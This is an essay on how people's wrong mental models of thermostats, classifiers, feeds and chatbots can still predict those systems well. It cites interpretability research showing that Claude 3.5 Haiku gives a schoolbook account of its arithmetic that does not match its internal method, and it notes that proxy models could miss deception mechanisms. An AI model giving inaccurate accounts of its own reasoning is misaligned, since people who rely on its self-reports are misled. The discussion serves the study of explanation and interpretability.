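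Another simplification, which made the network look at exactly one earlier bracket instead of spreading its attention, erred in the opposite direction. It matched the original until the brackets were nested more deeply than in training. On those deeper brackets, the original scored about 75% and the simplified version did slightly better. Someone who tested only familiar inputs would not notice that the first simplification would lead them to underestimate the network on unfamiliar inputs and the second to overestimate it.

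### The thermostat as a valve

People can use a home thermostat every day for years with a wrong idea of how it works. In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) interviewed people in Michigan about their heating and found two theories. According to the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room temperature and switches the furnace on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. Heating engineers consider this theory simplified but essentially right. According to the valve theory, the dial controls how much heat the furnace puts out, as a tap controls water.

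A well-educated man whom Kempton calls Bill held the valve theory in full. He compared the dial to a car's accelerator. When he was cold, he might turn the dial up high to get a lot of hot air quickly, then turn it down. He thought a house stayed at a steady temperature because the person at the dial had balanced the heat coming in against the heat escaping.

The furnaces ran at a constant rate, so Bill was wrong about the mechanism, but several of his theory's predictions were right. For example, it correctly predicts that a higher setting burns more fuel. A house loses heat roughly in proportion to the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures, and the furnace has to replace that heat. If it is 0°C outside, keeping a house at 21°C instead of 18°C takes about 17% more heat, since 21/18 ≈ 1.17. The valve theorist thinks the furnace burns more fuel because she has opened a valve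 wider, when it is actually replacing the extra heat lost through the walls.

For the same reason, she will correctly expect to save fuel by turning the dial down at night. She will also turn it up in colder weather, which should be unnecessary according to the feedback theory. This helps in many houses, because draughts and uneven heating leave some rooms colder than the one with the thermostat.

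The theory wrongly predicts how fast a cold house warms up. Suppose the house is at 12°C and she wants 20°C. The furnace runs at the same rate whether she sets the dial to 20 or 30, so the air reaches 20°C at the same time, but she expects it to get there sooner at 30. The theory also leads people to adjust the dial more often than they need to, and to waste fuel if they forget to turn it back down. It cannot explain why a furnace switches on and off while everyone is asleep.

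People kept the theory despite these failures for two reasons. First, the mistaken prediction about speed is hard to catch. A person who has just come in from the cold still feels cold when the air reaches the right temperature, because her clothes, the walls and the furniture have not warmed up yet. Air that is too warm for a while makes her comfortable sooner, so turning the dial up seems to work. Kempton supports this with physical reasoning and a thought experiment, not measurements. Second, people can add exceptions to the theory. When Bill remembered his parents' furnace coming on at night, he decided some thermostats must be more sophisticated than others. Seven months later he said he had probably gone back to using his own thermostat as before.

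The feedback theory can also produce errors. One man knew that the thermostat switched the furnace on and off, and concluded that turning it down at night saved nothing because the furnace would have to reheat the house in the morning. He overlooked that a cooler house loses less heat all night. Someone with the wrong theory of the mechanism would correctly say that turning the thermostat down at night saves fuel, while this man, whose theory is better, would say it doesn't.

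Kempton uses such cases to argue that the valve theory gives its users about as many useful predictions as the feedback theory, and that experts who simply call it wrong are applying a designer's standard to a user. His comparison may overrate the valve theory. Someone who holds the feedback theory can also turn up the dial because she wants the air warmer than usual for half an hour, and the husband's mistake came from his ignorance about heat loss. But Kempton argues that adding heat loss makes the feedback theory more complicated than most people want, while the valve theory gives the right advice without that complication.

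The evidence about how many people hold the theory is limited. Of the 12 people he interviewed in detail, two gave it in full and at least three in part. He combined this with surveys of 38 Welsh households and 43 students to estimate that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of it. He also had recordings from 26 New Jersey homes. In one, somebody changed the setting almost every waking hour, which he attributed to the valve theory, but he had not interviewed the residents and admitted that they might simply have disagreed about the temperature. *Case studies of mental models in home heat control*, a later study of British homes, also found people with distinct and inaccurate models of their heating. The feedback theory was recognisable among them, but the other theories from the literature were harder to identify clearly. The study supports the claim that people run their heating on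 wrong models more than it supports the claim that they divide neatly into two groups.

### Faithful outputs, false features

Lakkaraju and Bastani set out to show that someone could design a proxy rule to mislead, whereas nobody designed the valve theory for that purpose. A common way to explain an opaque system is to build a simple set of if-then rules that imitates it, and to grade the rules by their fidelity, the share of cases in which they give the same output as the system.

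Researchers took records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail in US state courts and asked 47 law students which of 37 features a system should and should not use to judge whether a defendant was risky. The students most often ruled out race and gender, and most often wanted the system to consider whether the defendant had been in jail before or had failed to appear in court. The researchers then built a classifier that used race and gender and ignored the two features the students wanted. They also wrote three simplified explanations of the classifier. They showed each of 41 students either the real classifier or one of the explanations, and asked whether the student would trust the system enough to deploy it.

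| What the student saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail record and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

All three explanations matched the classifier's predictions almost equally well, so the differences in trust came from the features they included. With only about ten students per group, the percentages are rough, but the gap between the explanations with and without race is too wide to be due to chance. The students had even been warned that the explanations were correlational, not causal.

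The study measured trust and did not ask anyone to predict the classifier's outputs, but we can estimate from its fidelity figures how a prediction test would have gone. Explanation 3 matched the classifier 98.2% of the time, so a student who memorized it and applied it without mistakes would have had about a 70% chance of getting 20 out of 20 predictions right (0.982²⁰ ≈ 0.70). She would have predicted the classifier almost perfectly while believing that it ignored race.

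Lakkaraju and Bastani also tried a remedy, giving six other participants an interactive tool that let them question the system, for instance about how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the system. Six people are too few to establish that the remedy works, but the result fits the mechanism, because the tool let them ask about the feature that the misleading explanations left out.

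*Faithful to What?* (2025) examined simple linear models that closely imitated a neural network's outputs. These imitations often predicted the real data worse than the network did, and sometimes worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. They matched most of what the network did but missed the structure that made the network predict better. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tested ways of training models to rely on the intended evidence. It found that researchers had to measure an explanation's fidelity separately, because they could not infer it from how plausible the explanation looked or how well the model resisted misleading shortcuts.

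Some researchers now require an explanation to have high fidelity before they interpret it, but don't treat fidelity as proof that the explanation is correct. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) describes simple models that stand in for a transformer that grades student writing. They used visible features of the text to reproduce 81% to 95% of the variance in the transformer's scores. The researchers interpreted the features only after checking this, and still warned that such explanations can establish only a limited amount about the transformer.

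The word "fidelity" adds to the confusion because it can mean agreement with a model's outputs, while *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) uses it for agreement with the mechanisms behind a prediction. An explanation can score 98% for agreement with outputs and still badly misrepresent the mechanisms, as the bail explanations did.

The same gap matters when researchers look for dangerous behaviour inside language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) discusses proxy models, which replace a network's internal activity with a simpler version that people can read. Even if researchers find no mechanism for deception in the proxy, the original network may still contain one, because two networks can produce the same outputs through different internal processes.

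### Whether a successful rule has captured something real

A defender of prediction tests can reply that a rule does not get 85% of new posts right by accident, so it must reflect some real regularity, and that knowing a real regularity is a kind of understanding.

This reply is right that new items rule out flukes, since a rule that just happened to fit the practice questions will fall back to about 50% on the test. But the regularity can be in the system, in the inputs or in both, and the score does not show which. For example, the toxicity rule may match the writing-quality ranking because angry posts tend to be badly written, or because the language model that rated the writing marked posts down for being angry. The first explanation is about the posts and the second is about the system. An agreement rate of 85% is compatible with either, but a person who holds the toxicity rule would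 understand the system much better if the second were true.

In other cases the regularity can only be in the inputs. A system that sorts by date ignores politics, yet a rule that puts right-wing posts first agreed with it on 72% of pairs. The newer posts in the sample must have leaned right. One participant in Popowski and colleagues' study ranked the post with fewer words higher and got 87% right, although the system ignored length and used a ratio of likes, retweets and views. Two others scored almost perfectly by ranking posts lower if they were 15, 16 or 17 days old, although their system counted words like "I" and "me". A week later the same posts would have been 22 to 24 days old, and the rule would have been useless even though the system had not changed.

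This suggests testing the reply in a given case by changing the inputs, with the system kept fixed, and checking whether the rule still works. The rule about 15-day-old posts fails at once, but part of the valve theory passes. A higher setting will still burn more fuel in a different house or a different winter, because of the physics of heating a house. Bill had the wrong explanation for a real regularity in the heating system and the building around it.

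People encounter a system with its usual inputs, so a regularity in those inputs is worth knowing as long as they stay the same. But it doesn't help someone who has to judge the system. The misleading bail explanations predicted the classifier's outputs because, in those records, other features of a defendant carried much of the same information as race and gender. This overlap is a fact about defendants in certain American courts between 1990 and 2009. In a court where the features were less closely linked, the explanations would start to mispredict, while the classifier would still use race.

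## Wrong beliefs about chatbots that still predict their answers

Popular beliefs about chatbots, like the valve theory of the thermostat, describe the machine badly, but people get by with them every day. Three are widespread. The lookup belief is that a chatbot finds its answers in a store of facts. The completion belief is that it produces whatever words are statistically likely to come next. The person belief is that it is something like a knowledgeable, polite person who reads a question, thinks about it and replies.

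The completion belief is the closest to the truth, because a language model does produce text one token at a time from probabilities. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) objects to it only as a complete account. After a model has learned to predict text, companies change what it does by training it further on human raters' preferences and connecting it to tools such as web search.

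### How common the beliefs are

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what an AI system is actually doing when it responds to a prompt. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), an analysis of the data, reports that 45% answered that it looks up the exact answer in a database, 28% that it guesses the next words from patterns it has learned, and 21% that it follows a script of prewritten responses. Prewritten responses are also stored answers, so about two-thirds held some form of the lookup belief. Regular users answered almost the same way, with 44% choosing the database and 27% the next words.

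Some people pick up the completion belief by reading about the technology. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), students explained why AI systems make things up, and most blamed the way the systems generate text. More than 40% of the comments on this point mentioned next-word prediction or probability. One student reported learning about it "upon doing some research". These students had a reason to look into the question, so their answers are weak evidence about what the general public believes.

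The Searchlight survey offered no option for the person belief, unless one counts the 6% who thought that a human in the background writes each answer. Other surveys come closer to measuring it. In January 2025, Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The increasingly human-like way people are engaging with language models* (2025) asked 500 American users about the chatbots they use. Of these users, 49% considered the models smarter than themselves, 39% thought the models could think and reason at least some of the time, and 22% said their main chatbot seemed to express empathy. A user can say that a chatbot seems empathetic without believing that it feels anything, so these figures probably overstate the belief.

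The words people use for chatbots can mislead in the same way. CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, an interview study in the United States and India, found that people lack a vocabulary for what chatbots do and instead use words for human processes, such as "thinking".

For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues asked Americans to complete the phrase "AI is like" in their own words. They collected 11,790 usable metaphors between May 2023 and August 2024. Of these, 9% compared AI to a search engine, 8% to an assistant, 5% to a library, 3% to a teacher and 2% to a friend. None of the 20 most common groups of metaphors was about predicting words, although some participants mentioned it. Over the period, metaphors that described AI as human-like became 34% more common, and comparisons to search engines became rarer.

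These percentages measure different things, so they cannot be added up or ranked. People also sometimes hold more than one of these beliefs. One participant described AI as "if google pretended to be a human", which combines two of them.

### Six requests

Suppose three users, each with one of these beliefs, predict how a chatbot will respond to six requests. The last column below gives the expected response of a leading chatbot in 2026, based on how these products work and not on an experiment. Individual products will differ.

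| Request | Lookup belief | Completion belief | Person belief | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | Paris | Paris | Paris | Paris |
| Give the full reference for an obscure article from 1987 | The exact reference, or "not found" | A plausible reference, perhaps invented | A vague memory and advice to check | With web search, usually the real reference; without it, a real one, an invented one or an admission of ignorance |
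| How many times does "r" occur in this long made-up word? | No answer, since nobody stored the word | A plausible number, often wrong | The right number, after counting | Usually the right number |
| The same question in two separate chats | Identical answers | The same gist in different words | The same gist in different words, perhaps with a reminder that she has asked before | The same gist in different words; a reminder only if the product keeps a memory of past chats |
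| Why did Einstein win the Nobel Prize for relativity? | No match | An answer that accepts the premise | A polite correction: he won it for the photoelectric effect | Usually a correction |
| You said that 36 + 59 is 95. How did you get that? | It looked the sum up | The explanation people usually write: carrying the one | The method it used: carrying the one | Carrying the one |

The question about France does not distinguish between the users. All three would get full marks on a test of well-known facts, because the agreement rate between any two of the beliefs would be close to 100%.

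When a user asks for an obscure reference, which belief best predicts the answer depends on the product. Lin distinguishes what a model has encoded in its weights from what is in the current conversation and from outside stores that the product can search. The weights hold a lossy compression of the training text, so a model working from them alone may produce a reference that looks right but does not exist. If the product searches the web first, the belief that the chatbot looks up its answers predicts the result well and is roughly true of the product, though still false of the model inside it.

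Letter-counting mistakes used to support the completion belief, which is that a chatbot "only predicts words". Chatbots receive text as tokens, not letters, and in 2024 some well-known ones claimed that "strawberry" contains two r's. Current chatbots can spell the word out before answering or run a short program that counts. Someone who learned the completion belief from the old failures would now expect a mistake and usually be wrong, even though the model still predicts tokens. Lin gives a similar case from genetics, in which a language model connected to genomics databases scored 0.83 on a set of questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Lin notes that the system had changed although the predictor had not.

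Asking the same question twice shows that the lookup belief is wrong, because a store of answers would return the same text each time, while a model samples its tokens at random. But if the company that runs the chatbot sets the model to always pick the most likely token, the two replies will be nearly identical, and someone who holds the lookup belief will predict this correctly for the wrong reason.

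A model trained only to continue text might well go along with the false premise in the question about Einstein, as the completion belief suggests. Further training on human preferences makes the model more likely to correct the premise. It can still go along with a false premise when few people know about the mistake or when the user insists.

The person belief does best on this count. Its only clear errors are about the obscure reference, when the product can search, and the reminder, when the product has no memory of past chats. A user with the completion belief could match it by learning about preference training, tools and sampling. A user with the person belief doesn't need to learn about these, because people already know how a polite, well-informed person behaves. Kempton defended the valve theory on similar grounds.

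None of these beliefs is precise enough to entail these predictions. A user with the lookup belief could decide that the database stores several wordings of each answer, just as Bill decided that some thermostats were more sophisticated than others. How users interpret a surprising reply also depends on what they already know. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) cites work by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro in which people with a computer science background treated a nonsensical reply as an error and carried on. Novices thought the chatbot had acted of its own accord, and found the reply uncanny.

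### Answering the question oneself

A user can predict "Paris" without any belief about how chatbots work. She answers the question herself and assumes that the chatbot will give the same answer. The same shortcut works for counting letters, for adding 36 and 59, and for Einstein's prize if she knows what he won it for.

How well it works depends on how accurate both of them are. Suppose the questions have yes/no answers, the user is right with probability p, the chatbot is right with probability q, and their mistakes are independent. They give the same answer when both are right or both are wrong, so

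share of correct predictions = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

A user may predict a chatbot's answers to yes-or-no questions by assuming it will give the answer she thinks is correct. If she is right on 90% of the questions and the chatbot is right on 60%, with independent errors, she predicts 0.54 + 0.04 = 58% of its answers, hardly better than chance. If a later version is right on 95%, she predicts 0.855 + 0.005 = 86%. Her accuracy rises by 28 points even though she has learned nothing more about how the chatbot works.

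On questions with many possible answers, two wrong answers rarely match, so the share is closer to pq. It still rises with q, from 54% to about 86% in the example. If a chatbot has picked up the same popular misconceptions as the user, their mistakes are not independent, and she predicts its answers even more accurately.

Prediction tests from different years are hard to compare because chatbots' accuracy changes. If users predicted 60% of a chatbot's answers in 2023 and predict 85% today, they may understand chatbots better, or the chatbot may be right more often. Higher accuracy also leaves fewer questions that can test whether users know a chatbot's weaknesses. A chatbot that is right 95% of the time will get an average of one question wrong on a 20-question test. For someone who already knows the subject, knowing the chatbot's weaknesses could help only on that question.

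Instructions like Hong and Roth's cannot rule out this shortcut, but a researcher can measure how much it contributes by asking participants for their own answers first, then separately scoring their predictions on the items where the system's answer differed. A participant who predicts those items well must know something about the system. One who gets them all wrong could have predicted the rest correctly just by knowing the subject.

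### How one model added 36 and 59

Someone can correctly predict a chatbot's answers to arithmetic problems while holding a false belief about how it works them out, even if that belief comes from the chatbot's own output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found such a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company had released in October 2024.

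A single neuron in a model like this usually takes part in many unrelated tasks, so studying neurons one by one reveals little. The researchers therefore built a replacement model that approximates the original using 30 million "features". Many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. For a given input, the researchers drew a graph of which features influenced which on the way to the output. They then checked the main links in many of their cases by suppressing or swapping features in the original model and watching what changed.

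For 36 + 59, the graph contained two pathways that ran in parallel.

- A rough pathway estimated the size of the sum. It went from "add something near 57" to "add something near 36 to something near 60", and from there to "the sum is near 92".
- A precise pathway dealt only with the last digit. It combined "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" and gave "the sum ends in 5".

Together, the two pathways determine the answer. The nearest numbers to 92 that end in 5 are 95, which is 3 away, and 85, which is 7 away, so the sum must be 95. The estimate of 92 is wrong, but the answer is still right as long as the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. Neither pathway carries a one from the ones column to the tens column.

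The researchers then asked the model for the sum in one word. It answered 95, and when they asked how it got that, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They also drew the graph for the answer in this exchange and found the same features as before, so the model had not switched to the schoolbook method when they phrased the question differently.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. It learned to explain sums by imitating the explanations in its training text, where people describe carrying, but it learned to do sums because training adjusted its weights in whatever way produced right answers. Training did not require its explanations to match its method.

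A user who reads the model's description and believes it will correctly predict 95 for this sum, and she will be right about every other sum that the model gets right. She will also correctly predict what the model says about its method. An explanation test that used the model's own account as the answer key would therefore give her full marks, although she is wrong about the process. She is right about one part of it, since the model does rely on a memorised fact that schoolchildren also use, that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5.

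The two methods should produce different errors. A child who forgets to carry gets 85, which is ten too low, and makes this mistake only in sums that need a carry. If the model's rough estimate were off by more than 5, its answer could be ten too high or ten too low, and this could happen in any sum. Someone who collected enough of the model's mistakes might be able to tell from its outputs alone which method it uses, but a model that rarely gets two-digit sums wrong makes few of them.

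Swapping features gives stronger evidence. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in a list of scientific references, just before the model wrote the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's numbering starts from about 1960, so the model had to add 36 to 1959 to get 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding a 9 and a 9, the model wrote 1998 instead. Since 9 + 9 ends in 8, this is what should happen if the feature does what its label suggests.

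Another case from the same research counts against simple versions of the lookup and completion beliefs. The model correctly completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". The graph showed an intermediate step, in which "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, the model wrote "Sacramento". They also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so something like lookup took place alongside the reasoning.

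As for completion, a model that predicts one word at a time can still plan the end of a line of verse before starting it, though one might expect otherwise. In about half of the poems the researchers looked at, features for a possible rhyme word were already active before the line began. When they inserted features for a different end word in 25 poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

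The method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and the published cases are successes. The graphs also describe the replacement model, which captures the original imperfectly. Claude 3.5 Haiku is two years old, and newer models may add numbers differently. Many chatbots now write out their working before they answer, or pass a sum to a calculator. A chatbot that wrote out the carrying steps first could describe them accurately afterwards, but one that used a calculator and then described carrying would still be wrong, though about a different process.

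### Is the person belief wrong or only coarse?

The belief that a chatbot is a person predicts the chatbot's answers so well that it may seem to be more than a convenient fiction. Daniel Dennett's theory of the intentional stance, which explained how a spectator can foresee that a chess engine will win, gives one reason to think so.

Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. *Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with an alarm clock. One can say that it buzzes because a circuit closed, because its makers designed it to ring at the set time, or because its owner wants enough time before leaving for work. The last explanation refers to the owner's aims, whereas Dennett's intentional stance treats the system itself as having beliefs and goals. Someone taking that stance predicts that the system will do what is rational given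 those beliefs and goals.

Dennett argued in "True Believers" (1981) that having beliefs just amounts to being reliably predictable by this strategy. He also required that the strategy let us predict something we could not easily predict without it. We could "predict" that a lectern will stay where it is because it believes it is standing in the best place in the world, but we already knew it would stay there. The strategy meets this requirement for chatbots. Nobody can work out a reply from billions of weights by hand, but a user who assumes that the chatbot knows what Einstein won his prize for and aims to be helpful will foresee the correction at once.

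Ned Block's "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981) made what became the standard objection to judging minds by behaviour. Block imagined that programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place within an hour and store them all in a machine. Whenever someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. Its replies would be as sensible as a person's, but Block thought the machine had no more intelligence than a toaster and that all the intelligence belonged to the programmers. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it.

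Block's machine works the way people with the lookup belief think a chatbot works, by retrieving stored answers. Someone who believed the machine was a person would predict its answers as well as they would predict those of a chatbot or a person in another room. So if Block is right, successful prediction cannot show that the answers come from a person or from anything with beliefs.

Block needs the machine only to be possible in principle. If two systems could behave alike while only one of them is intelligent, then intelligence is not the same thing as behaviour, even if nobody could build the machine. A conversation of only 100 words, with 10 sensible ways to continue at each word, could go 10¹⁰⁰ different ways, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any real system that can hold such conversations must therefore generate its replies from something far more compact than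 a list of them.

Dennett's essay "Real Patterns" (1991) offers a different defence, arguing that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a full list, even if the description contains some errors. Take a string of 1,000 letters that alternates between A and B, except for 10 misprints. Listing every letter takes 1,000 bits. Stating the rule and the positions of the misprints takes far fewer, because each position takes about 10 bits, or 100 bits in all. The alternation therefore counts as real despite the misprints. With 100 misprints, the positions alone would take about 1,000 bits, and this description would save nothing.

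For Dennett, beliefs and goals are patterns of this kind in what a system does. "It knows a lot and wants to help" is a short description that fits an enormous number of replies, with exceptions. The pattern exists whatever machinery produces it. Dennett can therefore accept that Block's machine differs inside from a person and that the difference matters for many purposes. But he denies that the difference makes the pattern in its conversation less real. Block's supporters will answer that nobody disputed the pattern, and that a short description of the machine's replies does not settle their question, which was whether the machine thinks.

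Whether a user is wrong to think of a chatbot as a person depends on what she includes in that belief. By Dennett's standard, she is right if she says that a chatbot knows the capital of France, and her belief is only imprecise. She can improve it by adding exceptions, for example that the chatbot will not recognise her in a new chat unless the product stores information about her. Block would want to know what happens inside the chatbot before agreeing that she is right. The Dallas case gives him some evidence of an internal step that represents Texas, although it comes from one small model.

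Lin is more sceptical than Dennett. He thinks current models have a good deal of functional understanding but no unified beliefs or intentions, and he would reserve such words for carefully specified functional roles. Part of this disagreement can be tested. If a chatbot denies in one chat what it asserted in another, or changes its answer when the user rewords the question, treating it as having a settled belief will predict it badly, and by Dennett's standard it would not have that belief.

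A user who says that the chatbot carried the one is making a claim about a particular process, and for Claude 3.5 Haiku that claim was false. Adding exceptions can't make it true, and Dennett's theory can't be used to defend it, because the intentional stance doesn't describe how a system does arithmetic. The same applies to claims about feelings. In Imagining the Digital Future Center's *From the 2026 survey* (2026), one respondent trusted AI "because he's completely aware of who I am". If the product keeps notes on this person, treating it as knowing them will predict its replies, but those replies would read the same with or without any awareness behind them.

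Thinking of a chatbot as a well-read acquaintance does little harm when someone asks it for facts. The belief becomes risky when they ask why the chatbot rejected a job application or recommended a drug, and treat the reply as they would a person's honest account of their reasons.

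## People who predict correctly and explain wrongly

To find out which rule a person uses to make predictions, researchers can also ask them to explain the system. Two experiments published in 2026 did this, one with ranked feeds and one with labelled curves. In each, between 40% and 50% of the people who predicted well explained the system poorly.

### Stated rules for ranked feeds

After the thirty test questions, Popowski and colleagues asked their 1,250 participants to describe how they thought the algorithm had ranked the posts. Two of the researchers rated how well every description matched the algorithm, from 0 (no real match) to 3 (a complete match).

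People whose description matched completely predicted 97.5% of the pairs correctly, and those with a strong match (a rating of 2) predicted 90%. Those whose description was entirely wrong averaged 55%, hardly better than guessing. People who found the right rule could nearly always apply it, and most wrong rules did little to help people predict.

But some wrong rules worked very well. About 8% of participants, or 100 people, got at least 80% right with a description that matched weakly or not at all. Luck cannot explain this, because a person guessing on thirty pairs has a 0.07% chance of getting 24 or more right. We would expect about one such score among 1,250 guessers.

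Only 133 people (11%) gave a description that was a strong or complete match. Even if all 133 scored 80% or more, there would be about 233 high scorers, 43% of whom had a poor model of the algorithm. If some of the 133 scored lower, that share would be higher.

The figure of 133 may be wrong, because two of the published figures conflict. The researchers had expected people to do well when an algorithm used a single concept that comes easily to mind and applied it much as a person would. Five of the 25 algorithms met these conditions, including those that ranked by likes and by date. The paper reports that 125 people had a good model of one of these five, and that they were 61% of the people who saw one. But about 250 people saw one, and 125 is half of that. If 61% is correct, about 160 people in the whole study had a good model, and the share of high scorers with a poor model could be as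 low as 38%.

The theory did well. People predicted those five algorithms with 85% accuracy and the other twenty with 54%. Of the roughly 1,000 people who saw one of the other twenty, only eight described it well. So if just nine people in that group scored high with a poor model, most of its high scorers would be wrong about the algorithm. The woman who went by word count and the two people who went by a post's age are three such people.

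The woman who counted words wrote that she was "always proven right" for doing so. She was describing her own method and may have had no opinion about what the algorithm did. A researcher who marks her answer as a false belief about the system may be reading too much into it, because a person can accurately say how she chose without being able to say how the system chooses.

### Stated rules for curves

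The curves that Baer and colleagues used left less room for accidental correlations. Each curve was a computer-generated random wiggle with either a peak or a valley added to a short stretch of it, at a random place. The simulated AI labelled curves with an added peak "A" and those with an added valley "B". Because the wiggle already had peaks and valleys of about the same size, nobody could tell which one mattered just by looking.

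Participants therefore also saw a heatmap, a band of colour meant to mark the part of the curve on which the AI had based its decision. One group saw it in the right place. For the other three, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered that part. Even a correct heatmap showed only where to look, so participants still had to notice whether the curve went up or down there, and learn from 20 practice trials with feedback which label went with which shape.

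After 20 more trials without feedback, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used. Two coders marked each description correct if it named the local peaks or valleys, incorrect if it named something else, and "none" if it named no feature of the curve.

| Heatmap overlap | People | Average accuracy | Named the rule | Named a wrong rule | Named no rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 | 31 | 6 |
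| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 | 25 | 9 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 | 37 | 9 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 | 33 | 13 |

Nobody in the bottom two groups got more than 75% right, so only the top two are useful for studying people who predict well. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test trials right. Of these 23, 12 named the correct rule, 9 named a wrong one and 2 named none.

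At 85% overlap, slightly more people named the rule, but only 8 of the 17 who did so scored 16 or more. One likely reason is that a heatmap lying partly beside the peak can still mislead someone who knows that peaks mean "A". Baer and colleagues also suspect that the coders were sometimes generous, since a brief mention of "peaks" could count as correct.

### How much a high score counts for

The results for fully correct heatmaps show how strongly a high score supports the claim that a person can name the rule. Of the 14 people who named it, 12 scored 16 or more. Of the 37 who did not, 11 did. Dividing one share by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

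(12/14) ÷ (11/37) ≈ 2.9

High scores were therefore about 2.9 times as common among people who could name the rule as among people who could not. Before we know someone's score, the odds that she can name the rule are 14 to 37, a probability of 27%. Learning that she scored 16 or more multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio:

(14/37) × 2.9 ≈ 1.1

Odds of 1.1 to 1 equal a probability of about 52%, so a high score raises the estimate from about one in four to about one in two.

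A low score is more informative. Only 2 of the 28 people (7%) who scored below 16 named the rule. We would expect this if the ability to predict were nearly necessary for knowing the rule but far from sufficient.

Guessing cannot explain the 11 high scorers who did not name the rule. Each guesser would have a 0.6% chance of a high score, so 37 guessers would produce about 0.2 high scores on average. These 11 people had learned something that helped them predict, even if their later explanations were wrong.

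The numbers are small, and Baer and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory. A 95% confidence interval for the likelihood ratio runs from about 1.7 to 4.9. Of the 23 high scorers, 12 could name the rule, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a third to 70%.

In the feed experiment, a high score was probably stronger evidence. About 100 of the 1,117 people with a poor model (9%) scored 80% or more. If everyone with a good model did so, the likelihood ratio would be about 11. But only 11% of participants had a good model, so the probability that a high scorer had one would still be just 57%. To interpret a high score, a researcher needs to know how common the right model is among the people she tests, because if hardly anyone has it, most high scores may come from people with some other rule.

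### Knowing more than one can say

A person may know the rule without being able to put it into words, just as most people can speak their native language grammatically but cannot state its grammar. These calculations use her description to judge what she knows, so in that case the explanation test would be wrong about her and the prediction test right.

The best-known evidence for such tacit knowledge comes from experiments in which people ran an imaginary sugar factory. In each round they chose how many workers to employ and then saw how much sugar the factory had produced. Their target was 9,000 tons. Nobody told them the rule, which Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, write as

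P(now) = 2 × W − P(before)

where P is the output in thousands of tons and W is the number of workers in hundreds. In about two-thirds of the rounds, the computer also moved the output up or down by one step at random. If the factory has just made 6,000 tons and the player employs 700 workers, it makes 14 − 6 = 8 thousand tons. If she is pleased with this and keeps the same 700 workers, it then makes 14 − 8 = 6 thousand. The same choice gives different results, which makes the rule hard to work out.

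Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, found that practice made people better at controlling systems of this kind but no better at answering questions about them. Verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control. When the experimenters asked participants how they controlled the system, many protested that they were "unable to put it into words", according to *Implicit learning* (Dienes and Berry, 1997), a review of research on learning that people cannot easily report.

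The written questions listed earlier values of the workforce and the output, and people had to predict the next output. The experiment therefore showed that people can learn to steer a system without being able to predict it, which is different from predicting a system without being able to explain it. Only the request to describe their method directly tested whether people could state what they knew.

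Buchner and colleagues doubted that the successful players knew the rule even tacitly. They simulated 5,000 players who employed 900 workers in every round, regardless of what the factory did. On average, these players hit the target in about 10 of 30 rounds, with anything from 8,000 to 10,000 tons counting as a hit. The 38 students in the paper's first experiment made about 8 hits in their first 30 rounds and 9 in the next 30. Five of them had said it was important to keep the workforce near 900. These five may have stated everything they knew, and it was enough to do as well as the others.

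Buchner and colleagues also offered an explanation for an odder result, that better players tended to answer fewer questions correctly. Good players stay near the target and so see only a few of the factory's possible situations, while bad players see many. The questions covered the whole range, which favoured the bad players. The two new experiments support this account only weakly, because both produced the same negative relation between control and correct answers, but it was weak enough to be due to chance.

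Other experiments suggest that many players had no rule to state because, like the person with the memorised table, they remembered particular situations instead of learning a general rule. According to Dienes and Berry, people who had practised a hard version of such a task could respond correctly to situations they had handled successfully before, but did no better than chance on new ones.

Still, good evidence suggests that people sometimes know more than they say. William Stanley and colleagues asked people playing the sugar-factory game to write instructions after every ten rounds, and gave the instructions to newcomers. After a player suddenly improved, it took about forty more rounds before she wrote instructions that helped newcomers. So players acted on what they had learned well before they could explain it.

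### Why the objection fits one experiment better

The objection is quite convincing for the curves. Baer and colleagues mention the curve's trend, its variance (how much it moves up and down) and the location of the highlighted area as examples of wrong rules. If we take these as rules about the whole curve, none should predict the AI's labels better than chance. Turning a curve upside down changes an "A" into a "B" but leaves its variance the same. Reversing it from left to right changes a rising trend into a falling one but leaves the label the same. The location of the highlight was random and unrelated to the label.

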